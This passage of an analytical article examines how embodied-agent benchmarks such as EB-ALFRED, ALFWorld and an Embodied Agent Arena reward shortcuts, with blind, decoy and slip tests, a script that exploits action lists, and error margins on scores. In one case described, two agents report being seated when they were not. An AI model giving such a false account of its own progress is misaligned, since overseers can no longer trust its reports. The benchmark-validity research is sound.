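| Model | Own movements | Callable navigation |
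|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4V | 37.3 | 62.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 68.4 |
| o4-mini | 26.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.3 | 37.8 |

Every model does much better on the planning test, where it can call navigation commands, than when it controls its own movements, even though the planning test allows only 20 steps instead of 30. The gain varies enough between models to change their ranking. GPT-4V comes second when models control their own movements but sixth of the 15 on the planning test.

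Peng and colleagues then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one kind of help at a time. It did considerably better at moving objects and answering questions about a room when they let it teleport to a visible object or divided the task into steps. A command that pointed the camera at a visible object helped most in a task that required centring the object in the view.

Written descriptions of everything in view, based on the simulator's exact outlines, made no significant difference for Claude, which could already recognise most of what was in view. True labels doubled success in GOAT-Bench, but the agent there, Modular GOAT, relied on an older detector that missed many objects and so left them off its map. The descriptions also covered only the current image, while the GOAT-Bench labels improved a map that the agent kept for the whole episode. The effect of a privileged signal on one agent is therefore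 a poor guide to its effect on another.

### Is the help justified?

One defence of such help is that it isolates planning. If an agent has to steer around furniture, recognise a tomato and decide what to do with it, a failed episode does not show which of these it got wrong. Peng and colleagues use this argument for their own planning test, although they criticise such commands elsewhere. The argument is convincing when the score is presented as a planning score, and more so when the same models are also scored without the help.

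A second defence is that real robots already have detectors, maps and navigation software, and a language model would use these instead of controlling the wheels. *SPOC* describes providing object locations or a known map as common practice in tests that involve navigation. This defence justifies giving the agent this kind of help, but not making the help so accurate. A real robot's "find a tomato" command would sometimes fail, while the simulator's version goes to the right object whenever the scene has one.

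In the tomato task that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed, the robot made at least six trips to an object or an appliance. Suppose its navigation skill completes each trip with probability q, independently of the others, and the robot can't recover from a failure. The chance that all six trips succeed is then q⁶. By this rough calculation, a planner that always chose the right actions would finish the task about 74% of the time if q = 0.95, and about 53% of the time if q = 0.9.

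In practice, an agent could notice a failed trip and try again, which would reduce the loss, but noticing the failure and choosing another way are part of planning. If a robot brought the agent to a red apple, a good planner would check the image before slicing it. Error-free help makes this check unnecessary, so it removes some of the planning it is supposed to isolate.

Giving every agent the same help from the simulator is easier to justify when the aim is only to compare entries in one competition. In EmbodiedBench's competition, every entry has the same "find" skill and gets the same feedback, so a team may lead because its planner is better. However, its success rate still depends on that skill and feedback.

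### Estimates in place of the record

Recent agents increasingly work out for themselves information that earlier ones received from the simulator. The strongest example is NavHarness, which estimates its position from its camera. With GPT-6 Astra, its success rate on GOAT-Bench's unseen split is about 29 points higher than Modular GOAT achieved when given true labels and the simulator's position data. The two studies measure distance to the goal differently, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large. For navigation, the case that a robot could supply these signals itself is now much stronger than in 2024.

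During testing, *RoboAgent* judges for itself whether an action worked. It can also suggest where to look for an object that is out of view, but EB-ALFRED is a poor test of that ability because its "find" action already takes the agent to any object.

Limiting EB-ALFRED's "find" action to objects in view is a small change that would make it a better test. Peng and colleagues used this limit in their experiment, where the agent could teleport only to an object it could see and so still had to search. With the same limit, EB-ALFRED agents still wouldn't have to steer or avoid obstacles, but they would have to look for objects. Comparing scores with and without the limit would show how much of the current success rate depends on the simulator locating objects for the agent.

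The table lists what each benchmark supplies during a test, apart from the instruction or goal.

| Benchmark | Images | Other data | Help in carrying out actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED leaderboard | Colour | None | The simulator matches a rough mask to the best-fitting object |
| GOAT-Bench | Colour and depth | Position and heading; Modular GOAT also uses the goal's category | None |
| EB-ALFRED | Colour | Menu built from the scene; feedback with possible reasons for failure | "Find" goes to any object |
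| EB-Habitat | Colour | List of 70 skills; written feedback | Navigation goes to any receptacle |
| EB-Navigation | Colour | Whether each action was valid | None |
| EB-Manipulation | Colour, with numbered boxes | Coordinates of visible objects; whether each action was valid | A motion planner moves the arm between poses |
| NativeEmbodied, main tasks | Colour | Record of the agent's own actions | None for movement |
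| NativeEmbodied, planning test | Colour | Record of the agent's own actions | Callable navigation |

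## Whether a high score shows that the agent perceives its surroundings

Removing the images is a simple way to test whether an agent needs to see. Yang and colleagues did this in EmbodiedBench with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Environment | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o mini, images | GPT-4o mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
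| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

GPT-4o solved 174 of the 300 EB-ALFRED tasks without images and 169 with them. The difference could easily be chance, so the images may not have lowered the score, but there is no sign that they helped. In EB-Navigation, the same model solved 70% fewer tasks without images.

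The household result holds even for the visual-appearance subset, whose instructions identify objects by colour or shape. Without images, GPT-4o's score rose from 46% to 52% on this subset in EB-ALFRED and from 68% to 74% in EB-Habitat. A high score on this subset is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise colours and shapes.

The averages hide one large exception. On EB-Habitat's long-horizon tasks, GPT-4o fell from 64% to 36% without images.

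### The text that replaces the picture

An EB-ALFRED agent can put washed lettuce in the fridge from text alone, using the action menu, the "find" skill, the worked examples in the prompt and the feedback on failed actions. An agent told to use "the black table in the corner" may not need to know which table is black, because any object of the right class counts.

In EB-Habitat the agent has to search for objects, but it can do this without seeing. For example, it can try to pick up a toy airplane at each table and learn from the feedback whether it was there. Long tasks leave less room for wrong guesses, which may be why GPT-4o's score dropped so much on them.

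The low-level environments supply less text. In EB-Navigation, GPT-4o without images failed all 60 tasks in which the target starts out of view. Some of its successes on the other tasks may have been luck, since a robot that walks blindly across a room will sometimes pass the target, and it does not have to stop there to succeed. In EB-Manipulation, the model still had the objects' coordinates, but the list of coordinates calls them "object 1" and "object 2", so it had to guess which one was the star.

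### A 2026 test that withholds the text

No one seems to have published runs without images on EB-ALFRED for 2026 models. The closest equivalent is in *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 870 household tasks. As in EB-ALFRED, the agent chooses named skills and a program carries them out. But the only text the agent gets back is that the skill has finished, even if the program rejected the command, so it has to judge the outcome from images. Many instructions also leave out something the agent must see for itself. For example, an agent told to "clean the dishware that needs cleaning" has to find out which dishes are dirty.

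Wei and colleagues ran each model with normal images, with captions in place of images, and with black images. GPT-6 Astra wrote the captions without access to the instruction. The table shows success rates in percent for the four strongest of the ten models.

| Model | Images | Captions | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 27.7 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
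| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |

People solved 95.4% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra carried out 70.5% of the actions in a reference solution with normal images and 41.5% with black images. With black images, it could work out much of the routine from the instruction but rarely completed what the particular scene required.

Wei and colleagues also gave the models true information from the simulator. Telling them whether their last action had worked raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 points, while telling them the true state of every visible object raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. EB-ALFRED's feedback already tells agents whether their last action worked, which may partly explain why they can manage without images. However, SCOPER and EB-ALFRED differ in both tasks and feedback, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference matters.

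### ALFWorld: household tasks as text games

Another benchmark, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), turns ALFRED tasks into text games without images. The agent might read that it has arrived at a table and that it sees a mug and a tomato, then type a command such as "take mug 1". Heating, cooling and cleaning each take a single command. If a command fails or changes nothing, the game prints "Nothing happens."

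The games cover six of ALFRED's seven task types and leave out slicing. There are 3,553 games for training, 140 for testing in seen rooms and 134 for testing in unseen ones. The opening text lists every receptacle in the room, but not what is on or in it. Agents can travel only to receptacles, so they have to search for the object they need.

The original purpose was to train agents efficiently in text and then move them to the matching 3D rooms. The first agent, BUTLER, solved 35% of the unseen text games but only 10% of the unseen tasks when working from images. Later researchers have mostly used the text games on their own as a benchmark. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives credit for individual steps, and reported 90.8% success on the text games for a seven-billion-parameter model.

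At every step, GiGPO's agents receive a list of admissible actions, meaning all the commands the game will currently accept. Shridhar and colleagues tried such lists in 2020 and abandoned them. Their agents quickly overfitted, failed to learn what objects are for or what an action requires, and solved no tasks when moved to the 3D rooms.

### A script that solves every unseen game

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, asked how much an agent has to observe to do well in ALFWorld. They wrote a script called Patrol, which contains no language model. It works as follows:

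1. From the training games, it counts how often each class of object lies in each class of receptacle.
2. In a new game, it visits the receptacles in order of those counts and opens any that are closed.
3. At each stop, it checks one fact, which is whether the target object is there.
4. When it finds the target, it carries out a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, clean, place.

In one unseen game, the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Patrol tries cabinets 6 and 5, finds a bowl in cabinet 4, and finishes in ten steps.

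Patrol solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games. In one of its two failures, the ladle was on the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in its search order. ALFWorld's hand-coded expert solved 90.3% of the unseen games, even though it has access to the hidden state. Researchers who compare their agents only with this expert will think 90% is close to the ceiling.

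A second version of Patrol reads only the admissible-action list, not the description of the room. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" exactly when there is a bowl in cabinet 4 and the agent is standing there. This version also solved all 134 unseen games. The agent can therefore read from the list the one fact it was supposed to observe.

*Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) had already described this kind of leak in text adventure games. If "unlock box" is a valid command, there must be a locked box. When the researchers replaced every description and command with a meaningless code, their agent did about as well as with normal text, averaging 25% of the maximum score compared with 21%. But that agent trained and played on the same games, so it could memorise which codes led to points. Patrol's list-reading version doesn't need to memorise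 the game it is playing.

The scripts have an advantage over a language model because Chen and Chen wrote the sequence for each task type by hand, whereas a model has to work it out from the instruction. This is not very hard in ALFWorld, where the standard instructions come from two sentence templates per task type. Still, a high score is some evidence that an agent can follow simple instructions, but only weak evidence of perception.

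### Blind, decoy, slip and hint tests

Success in the normal game cannot show whether an agent relies on the description, the list or both. Chen and Chen therefore developed an evaluation protocol called LOOKOUT, which runs complete episodes under several kinds of disturbance:

- In the blind test, every description in the agent's input is empty, but the action list is still correct.
- In the decoy test, the list at every receptacle offers to take the target object, whether or not it is there. The descriptions are correct.
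- A combined test uses empty descriptions and decoy lists.
- In the slip test, each valid manipulation has a 30% chance of failing and leaving everything as it was.
- In the hint test, the instruction also names a receptacle where the agent can supposedly find the object. The hint is true in one version and false in the other.

They tested two general models, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and four agents that other researchers had trained from these models by reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO are older training methods than GiGPO. The table shows the percentage of unseen games in which each model or agent succeeded.

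| Agent | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy | Slip | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, reads descriptions | 100 | – | 100 | – | 33.6 | – | – |
| Patrol, reads the list | 100 | – | 18.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Patrol, retries failed actions | – | – | – | – | 100 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |
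| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |

GiGPO-7B solved three quarters of the games in the blind test, where it got no description of what was in front of it. Its score fell by 17.2 points in that test and 8.2 in the decoy test, but by 67.9 when Chen and Chen combined the two, so it can usually make up for the loss of one source of information with the other. Its 23.9% in the combined test is not far above the 18.7% of the list-reading script, which succeeds only if its early guesses about where to look are right.

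GRPO-1.5B beats PPO-1.5B in the normal game but falls behind it in the blind test, which removes the descriptions, so GRPO-1.5B evidently depends on them more.

Chen and Chen also removed the list completely, and no agent solved any game. They do not count this as evidence about perception, because the list also supplies the exact wording of the commands. GiGPO-7B, for instance, typed "coffee table 1" where the game accepts only "coffeetable 1".

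### Noticing that an action failed

The slip test concerns a different kind of observation, whether an action had its intended effect. The basic Patrol script never checks this. A cleaning task has three manipulations (take, clean, place), and the chance that none of them slips is 0.7³, or about 34%. Patrol's success rate of 33.6% is close to that, so it succeeded more or less only when nothing slipped. Adding a rule to repeat any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens" restored its success rate to 100% and added fewer than two steps per game.

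GiGPO-7B has apparently not learned this rule, since it repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games because it went back once the next command it needed was not admissible. This took an average of 7.4 extra steps per episode. A robot has no list of admissible commands and might carry on as if it were holding the bowl.

The effect of the false hint is harder to interpret. GiGPO-7B went to the named receptacle first in every unseen game, which is sensible when a user says where the bowl is. But a wasted trip should use only a few of the 50 allowed steps, and the agent solved 36 fewer games. It probably failed to resume a proper search after finding that the hint was wrong. Chen and Chen say the hint overrode the search order the agent had learned.

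### Responsiveness to a single change

Complete episodes mix many decisions, so LOOKOUT also measures how an agent reacts to one change in its input. Chen and Chen took 1,376 moments from episodes that the ALFWorld expert had solved and edited what the agent would see there. The four kinds of edit are:

- adding the target object where it was missing;
- removing it where it was present;
- replacing the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens";
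- showing a closed receptacle as open and empty.

They made each edit in the description alone, in the list alone, or in both. If x is the original input, x′ the edited one, and π(A | x) the probability that the agent chooses action A, the responsiveness is

R = σ × [π(A | x′) − π(A | x)].

Here A is the action whose probability the edit should change, and σ is +1 if the edit should raise that probability and −1 if it should lower it. An agent scores 1 if it fully follows the edit and 0 if it ignores the edit. The agent answers each prompt eight times, which gives an estimate of the probabilities.

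Suppose an agent is at a cabinet with no bowl in it and never tries to take one. After the edit, the description includes a bowl, and the agent tries to take it in four of eight answers. Its responsiveness is 1 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.5. If the edit instead removes a bowl and the agent's rate of trying to take one falls from 100% to 25%, the responsiveness is −1 × (0.25 − 1) = 0.75.

| Agent | Description edited | List edited | Both edited | Both edited, success reported as failure |
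|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| PPO-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

The first three columns of scores average over all four kinds of edit. The larger GiGPO agent responds more to the description and the smaller one more to the list, but their success rates don't show this difference. The last column agrees with the slip test, since only GRPO-1.5B responds much to a report of failure. If the average weights the four kinds of edit equally, GiGPO-7B must score about 0.91 on the other three when both sources change. It therefore responds well to changes in where objects are, but very little to whether its actions worked.

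As a control, Chen and Chen added irrelevant objects or reordered the object list. These edits changed GiGPO-7B's choices about as much as asking it again did, so the agent was not just reacting to any edit.

### How far the ALFWorld results reach

All six models belong to one family, none is close to the current frontier, and each agent played each game only once. Chen and Chen point out that agents trained without an action list, or on demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, may use their input differently. Decoys and slips never occur in training, so an agent may fail these tests because they are unfamiliar. Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on disturbed games. If it passed, the original failures would look more like a lack of practice than an inability to use the information.

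Patrol's success also depends on how predictably ALFWorld places objects. In homes where bowls are in unexpected places, the same search order would take longer and might exceed the step limit.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence about a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers replaced the task in ALFWorld with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still chose an action in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested a next step, for example when the agent had just carried an object to a shelf, but only 28.9% when the agent still had to choose an object or destination.

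This test removes the goal and keeps the surroundings, so it complements the blind test. GPT-5.6-Sol clearly uses the context, but in ALFWorld the context may make the next action so predictable that the model does not need to consult the task. Liu and colleagues looked at single decisions, so their figures do not measure how many games a model could finish without knowing the goal. They also gave a trained Qwen3-8B agent a new task mid-episode. In one case, the agent correctly restated that it should put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

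### Applying the tests to ALFRED and EB-ALFRED

The original ALFRED does not have the action-list leak, because its agents receive no such list. The baseline network without images completed almost no tasks. Patrol's search order could still work in ALFRED, since ALFWorld's rooms and tasks come from there. To test this, a team could keep an existing ALFRED agent's vision and navigation but use a table of frequencies to choose where it looks. If success hardly changed, the agent's own choice of where to search would be contributing little.

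EB-ALFRED's menu reveals less than ALFWorld's list because it does not change as the agent moves. But an agent in EB-ALFRED may need to observe even less than Patrol does, because the "find" action removes the need to search. A script could identify the task type and the objects from the instruction, then carry out a fixed sequence without reading anything the simulator returns. Its success rate would measure the share of EB-ALFRED tasks that require no observation.

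A second experiment would remove images and text feedback together. Yang and colleagues removed only one at a time. Separate tests are not enough, because GiGPO-7B's score dropped little until both were removed. Running a current model with both sources, with each alone, and with neither would show how much it relies on each.

The slip test would also be informative in EB-ALFRED if the simulator stopped reporting failures in text, because the agent would then have to see that the mug was still on the counter. Chen and colleagues already withhold such messages in VIGIL, as do Wei and colleagues in SCOPER.

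### Shortcut tests in navigation and video

Researchers have run such tests on navigation for years. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) examined how well agents for visual navigation and question answering do with a single type of input.

*Lost on Campus* (2026), a navigation benchmark for multimodal models, includes several simple policies for comparison. One acts at random, another goes forward half the time and otherwise acts at random, and a third compares images and picks the action with the highest similarity score. The paper concludes that matching images is not enough to solve its navigation task.

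Such comparisons matter most when the success condition is loose. On routes of 5 to 10 m, Qwen3.5-27B came within 5 m of the goal in 59.5% of cases but within 2.5 m in only 18.1%. An agent that starts 6 m from the goal can meet the 5 m condition by moving 1 m closer. EB-Navigation has no published score for a random policy that favours moving forward. Testing such a policy would show how much of GPT-4o's 17.4% score without images is luck.

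*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models clearly depend on sight to answer questions about video. Without the videos and the information derived from them, GPT-5.6-Sol's overall score fell from 37.0 to 20.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 38.2 to 19.4. On the four-choice questions, models without video scored between 22% and 26%, about what guessing would give. The models only answer questions in this test, so they can't learn from failed actions or work out the answer from a list of commands.

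## What averages hide about an agent

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.0% on EB-ALFRED and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.3%, a difference of only five tasks in 300. The gap between GPT-4o's scores with and without images is just as small. EmbodiedBench reports these scores without error margins, so readers have to work out for themselves which differences are meaningful.

### How far chance can move a score

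A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen. If an agent would solve a share p of all such tasks, its success rate on n of them will fall, 95% of the time, within about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table gives this margin for an agent that solves half of its tasks.

| Number of tasks | Example | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The ALFRED tasks in the study by Huang and colleagues | ±22 |
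| 50 | One subset of EB-ALFRED | ±14 |
| 157 | All the planning tasks in that study | ±8 |
| 300 | All of EB-ALFRED | ±6 |

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but the tasks in EB-ALFRED are not. Gu and colleagues divide them into 130 groups of related tasks. If a model always solved either all or none of the tasks in each group, the margin of error for a score of 50% would grow from 5.7 points to at least 8.6.

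Conclusions about single subsets need particular care. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on EB-Habitat's long tasks by 64% to 58%, a difference of three tasks out of 50. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o is better at long-horizon planning. On EB-ALFRED's long tasks, GPT-4o leads by one task. The gap is too large to put down to chance only in EB-Navigation, where GPT-4o completed 33 of the 60 long tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 16, but those tasks mostly test searching.

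### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If Claude and Gemini had each attempted a different random set of 300 tasks, the margin on the difference between them would be about 7.7 points, far more than the actual difference of 1.7. But they attempted the same tasks, which allows a paired comparison. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't help to separate them. Let b be the number of tasks that only Claude solved and c the number that only Gemini solved. The difference in success rate is (b − c) / n, and its margin is roughly

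1.96 × √(b + c) / n.

Suppose Claude solved 45 tasks that Gemini failed, and Gemini solved 40 that Claude failed. The margin of error on the difference between their success rates is then 6.0 points. If the counts were 15 and 10, the margin of error would be 3.3 points. The more often the two models succeed or fail on the same tasks, the smaller the difference that a paired comparison can detect.

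Even a paired test would not make Claude's lead significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence for Claude would be strongest if the models disagreed on only five tasks and Claude solved all five. A fair coin lands the same way five times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For larger differences, significance depends on b and c, the numbers of tasks that only one of the two models solved, which can't be recovered from two averages. Benchmark teams could solve this by publishing each model's result on every task.

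Running an agent several times reduces the uncertainty from randomness in its runs, but not that from the choice of tasks. If an agent always solves the same 25 of 50 tasks and always fails the other 25, every run gives the same score, and the margin of error from the choice of tasks stays at 14 points. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving each task on each run, averaging three runs narrows the margin to about 8 points.

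Some agents' scores vary more between runs than others'. Huang and colleagues asked their agents 220 questions about spatial relations, in most cases five times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. Opus 5.5 averaged 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so a single run could easily have put it ahead of Astra or well behind. The team ran its planning and manipulation tasks only once, so it could not measure the variation on those.

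### When partial credit reverses the order

Gemini 1.5 Pro met a larger share of goal conditions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 300 EB-ALFRED tasks. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tasks completed | Goal conditions met | Conditions met in failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 65.3% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 67.4% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 65.1% | 20% |

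Claude either finished a task or achieved almost nothing. On the 50 base tasks it scored 72% both with and without partial credit, so its 14 failures earned none. GPT-4o completed fewer tasks than Claude but got further in the ones it failed, so its deficit shrinks from 7.7 points to 0.2 with partial credit.

The reversal between Claude and Gemini is small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's result is more informative because it shows that a model can be clearly behind on one measure and level on the other. Yang and colleagues keep full completion as the main score because completing the task is the aim. That seems right for a user who asked for a hot potato slice, but for a developer, GPT-4o's half-finished episodes may be the easier failures to fix.

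### From subtasks to whole episodes

A person who asks a GOAT-Bench agent for seven objects might care less about its subtask success rate than about how often it finds all seven. At a subtask rate of 60%, if the searches were independent, that would happen in

0.6⁷ ≈ 2.8%

of episodes.

The seven searches are not independent, since they all take place in the same home and the agent keeps the same map and memory. An agent that misjudges its position early on may misplace everything it sees afterwards, and each search starts where the last one ended. Homes also differ in difficulty. If an agent finds 90% of objects in half of the homes and 30% in the other half, its average is 60%, but it completes (0.9⁷ + 0.3⁷) / 2, or about 24%, of its episodes. With the same average, it would complete 60% of episodes if it found everything in some homes and nothing in the others, and none if it missed at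 least one object in every home.

Agents with the same subtask success rate can have very different whole-episode success rates, so a benchmark has to report both, as Zhao and colleagues did for GPT-6 Astra.

Agents with similar results on the first goal of a sequence can also differ greatly by the third. CALVIN is a robot-arm benchmark in which an agent must achieve five goals in a fixed order, such as fetching a block and then stacking it. Huang and colleagues gave ten agents the same ten sequences. The agents achieved the first goal in 60 of the 100 episodes and all five goals in nine. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each achieved the first goal in seven or eight of their ten episodes, but Astra achieved the third in seven episodes and Fable in none.

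Part of this gap comes from factors other than skill at handling blocks. Fable lost 34 rounds to syntax errors in the code it wrote to control the arm, and it had 16 rounds per episode, while Astra had 20.

### Ten agents in the Embodied Agent Arena

The CALVIN sequences are part of the Embodied Agent Arena, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026. Its 1,000 cases come from 32 existing sources and a new set of 168 geometry questions. In 660 cases the agent answers a question about fixed images or video, such as how far a camera has moved, which of two objects is nearer, or where to grip a pair of scissors. The other 340 are interactive, with 157 planning tasks and 183 manipulation tasks, one of which is scored on its own scale and doesn't count towards the success rate.

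The agents act through each source's own commands. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the fourth column, which shows the number of tasks solved out of 20 from ALFRED and 20 from a version of ALFWorld with images.

| Agent | Spatial questions | Planning | ALFRED and ALFWorld, of 40 | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 80.3 | 29 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 70.1 | 30 | 44.0 |
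| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 13 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 12 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4 | 48.4 | 6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.7 | 44.6 | 7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9 | 36.9 | 5 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6 | 31.2 | 5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.6 | 19.1 | 4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0 | 19.1 | 4 | 11.0 |

Astra leads in planning, Opus 5.5 in manipulation and Gemini 4 Argon on the spatial questions. A model can do well at one of these and much worse at another. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max answers spatial questions almost as well as Astra but completes fewer than half as many planning tasks.

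Only eight of the 157 planning tasks were solved by all ten agents, and 15 were solved by none. If each agent found all the tasks equally hard, and the agents failed independently, even one task of either kind would be unlikely. The tasks must therefore differ widely in difficulty, and an agent's average depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks.

Seven of the eight tasks that every agent solved come from VirtualHome, where agents write short symbolic programs. Choosing the best agent for each task would help a little. Astra solved 126 tasks, at least one of Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved 137, and at least one of the ten agents solved 142.

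### What "planning" consists of

Almost half of the planning tasks (73) come from ScienceWorld, a text-only simulator of school science experiments. Fable solved 59 of these, which is why its planning score is 63.7% even though it solved only 13 of the 40 household tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld. Gemini 4 Argon's planning score is only six points higher, but it solved 30 of the 40. Anyone choosing a model for a household robot would learn much more from those 40 tasks than from the overall planning score.

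On the ALFRED tasks, Astra solved 15 of 20, Gemini 4 Argon 14 and Fable 7, and no other agent solved more than three. With so few tasks, Astra's 75% success rate means its true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. These results aren't comparable with the ALFRED leaderboard or the EB-ALFRED scores, because the agents have commands for searching and navigating, up to 120 steps, and eight rounds of writing code. Astra failed 11 of the 40 household tasks, each time when it ran out of its budget.

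An agent can fail an ALFRED task over a small detail. In one task, the agent has to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. DeepSeek cleaned the soap and placed it in the object called "Bathtub", which met one of three goal conditions. The goal required "BathtubBasin", the inner part. Gemini 3.8 Flash first made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin and succeeded. Both agents understood the chore, but their scores differed because only Gemini found the simulator's name for the right surface.

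The averages also combine tasks that share a name but test different things. In VirtualHome, sitting is a command in a symbolic program, and eight of the ten agents solved all three sitting tasks. In HumanCLAW, the agent must walk a simulated body to a seat and sit down on it, and no agent solved any of the eight sitting tasks.

The attempts behind these zeros were very different. Fable never found the seat. Gemini 4 Argon came within 20 cm of it and issued a "sit" action in seven of the eight tasks, and Astra did so in five, but the body never ended up seated. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek both reported being seated and stopped. The program that checks the pose does not show which condition was not met. Since none of the 80 attempts succeeded, a reference run that passes the check would be useful to rule out a fault in the test.

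### How the weighting picks the winner

Opus 5.5 solved 87 of the 182 manipulation tasks and Gemini 4 Argon solved 80. But 50 of those tasks come from one source, RoboTwin, where Opus solved 23 and Gemini 14. Without RoboTwin, Gemini leads 66 to 64. When Huang and colleagues weight the 13 sources equally, Gemini leads 47.4% to 44.5%.

Weighting the sources equally isn't neutral either, because each of the five tasks from robosuite, another source, then counts ten times as much as a RoboTwin task. The ranking depends on a judgment about which tasks matter, which can't be derived from the data.

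GOAT-Bench has the same problem on a smaller scale, as its overall ranking of agents does not match the ranking for each form of goal. On the hardest new objects, the Skill Chain scored 15.7% with category names and 45.3% with photographs. The same agent would average 30.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 39.4% on a test with four photographs for every name.

Another weakness of the manipulation ranking is that the agents had different limits. In the CALVIN episodes, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek had 40 rounds and two hours, while the other seven agents had 16 or 20 rounds and one hour. Astra's third place might partly reflect this difference. Fable's score is also slightly too low because nine of its results are missing and count as failures.

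### LIBERO-Agent: success three times out of three

*LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes reliability in its score. Each of seven agents directly controls a simulated robot arm, in movements of up to 5 cm along each axis, and chooses which camera images, depth data and force readings to inspect. In one task, the agent has to find the heaviest of three identical-looking mugs. One agent, Astra, did this by lifting each mug and reading the force on the gripper.

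The main suite has ten tasks that test perception, ten short manipulation tasks and ten long ones. Each agent attempts every task three times, from the same starting state, with 30 minutes per attempt. If yᵢ₁, yᵢ₂ and yᵢ₃ are the results on task i (1 for success, 0 for failure), then over n tasks

stable success = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ₁ × yᵢ₂ × yᵢ₃,

mean success = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ₁ + yᵢ₂ + yᵢ₃) / 3.

Astra wiped up a spill in two of three attempts. The task counts as two thirds of a success toward its mean success and as zero toward its stable success.

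The next table compares the two in percent. The means come from adding up the published results for each task. The "cubed" columns show what stable success would be if all the tasks in a group were equally hard for the agent and its attempts were independent.

| Agent | Perception: mean | Cubed | Stable | Short tasks: mean | Cubed | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 58 | 70 |
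| Claude Opus 5 | 93 | 81 | 80 | 53 | 15 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 58 | 60 | 43 | 8 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67 | 30 | 30 | 37 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

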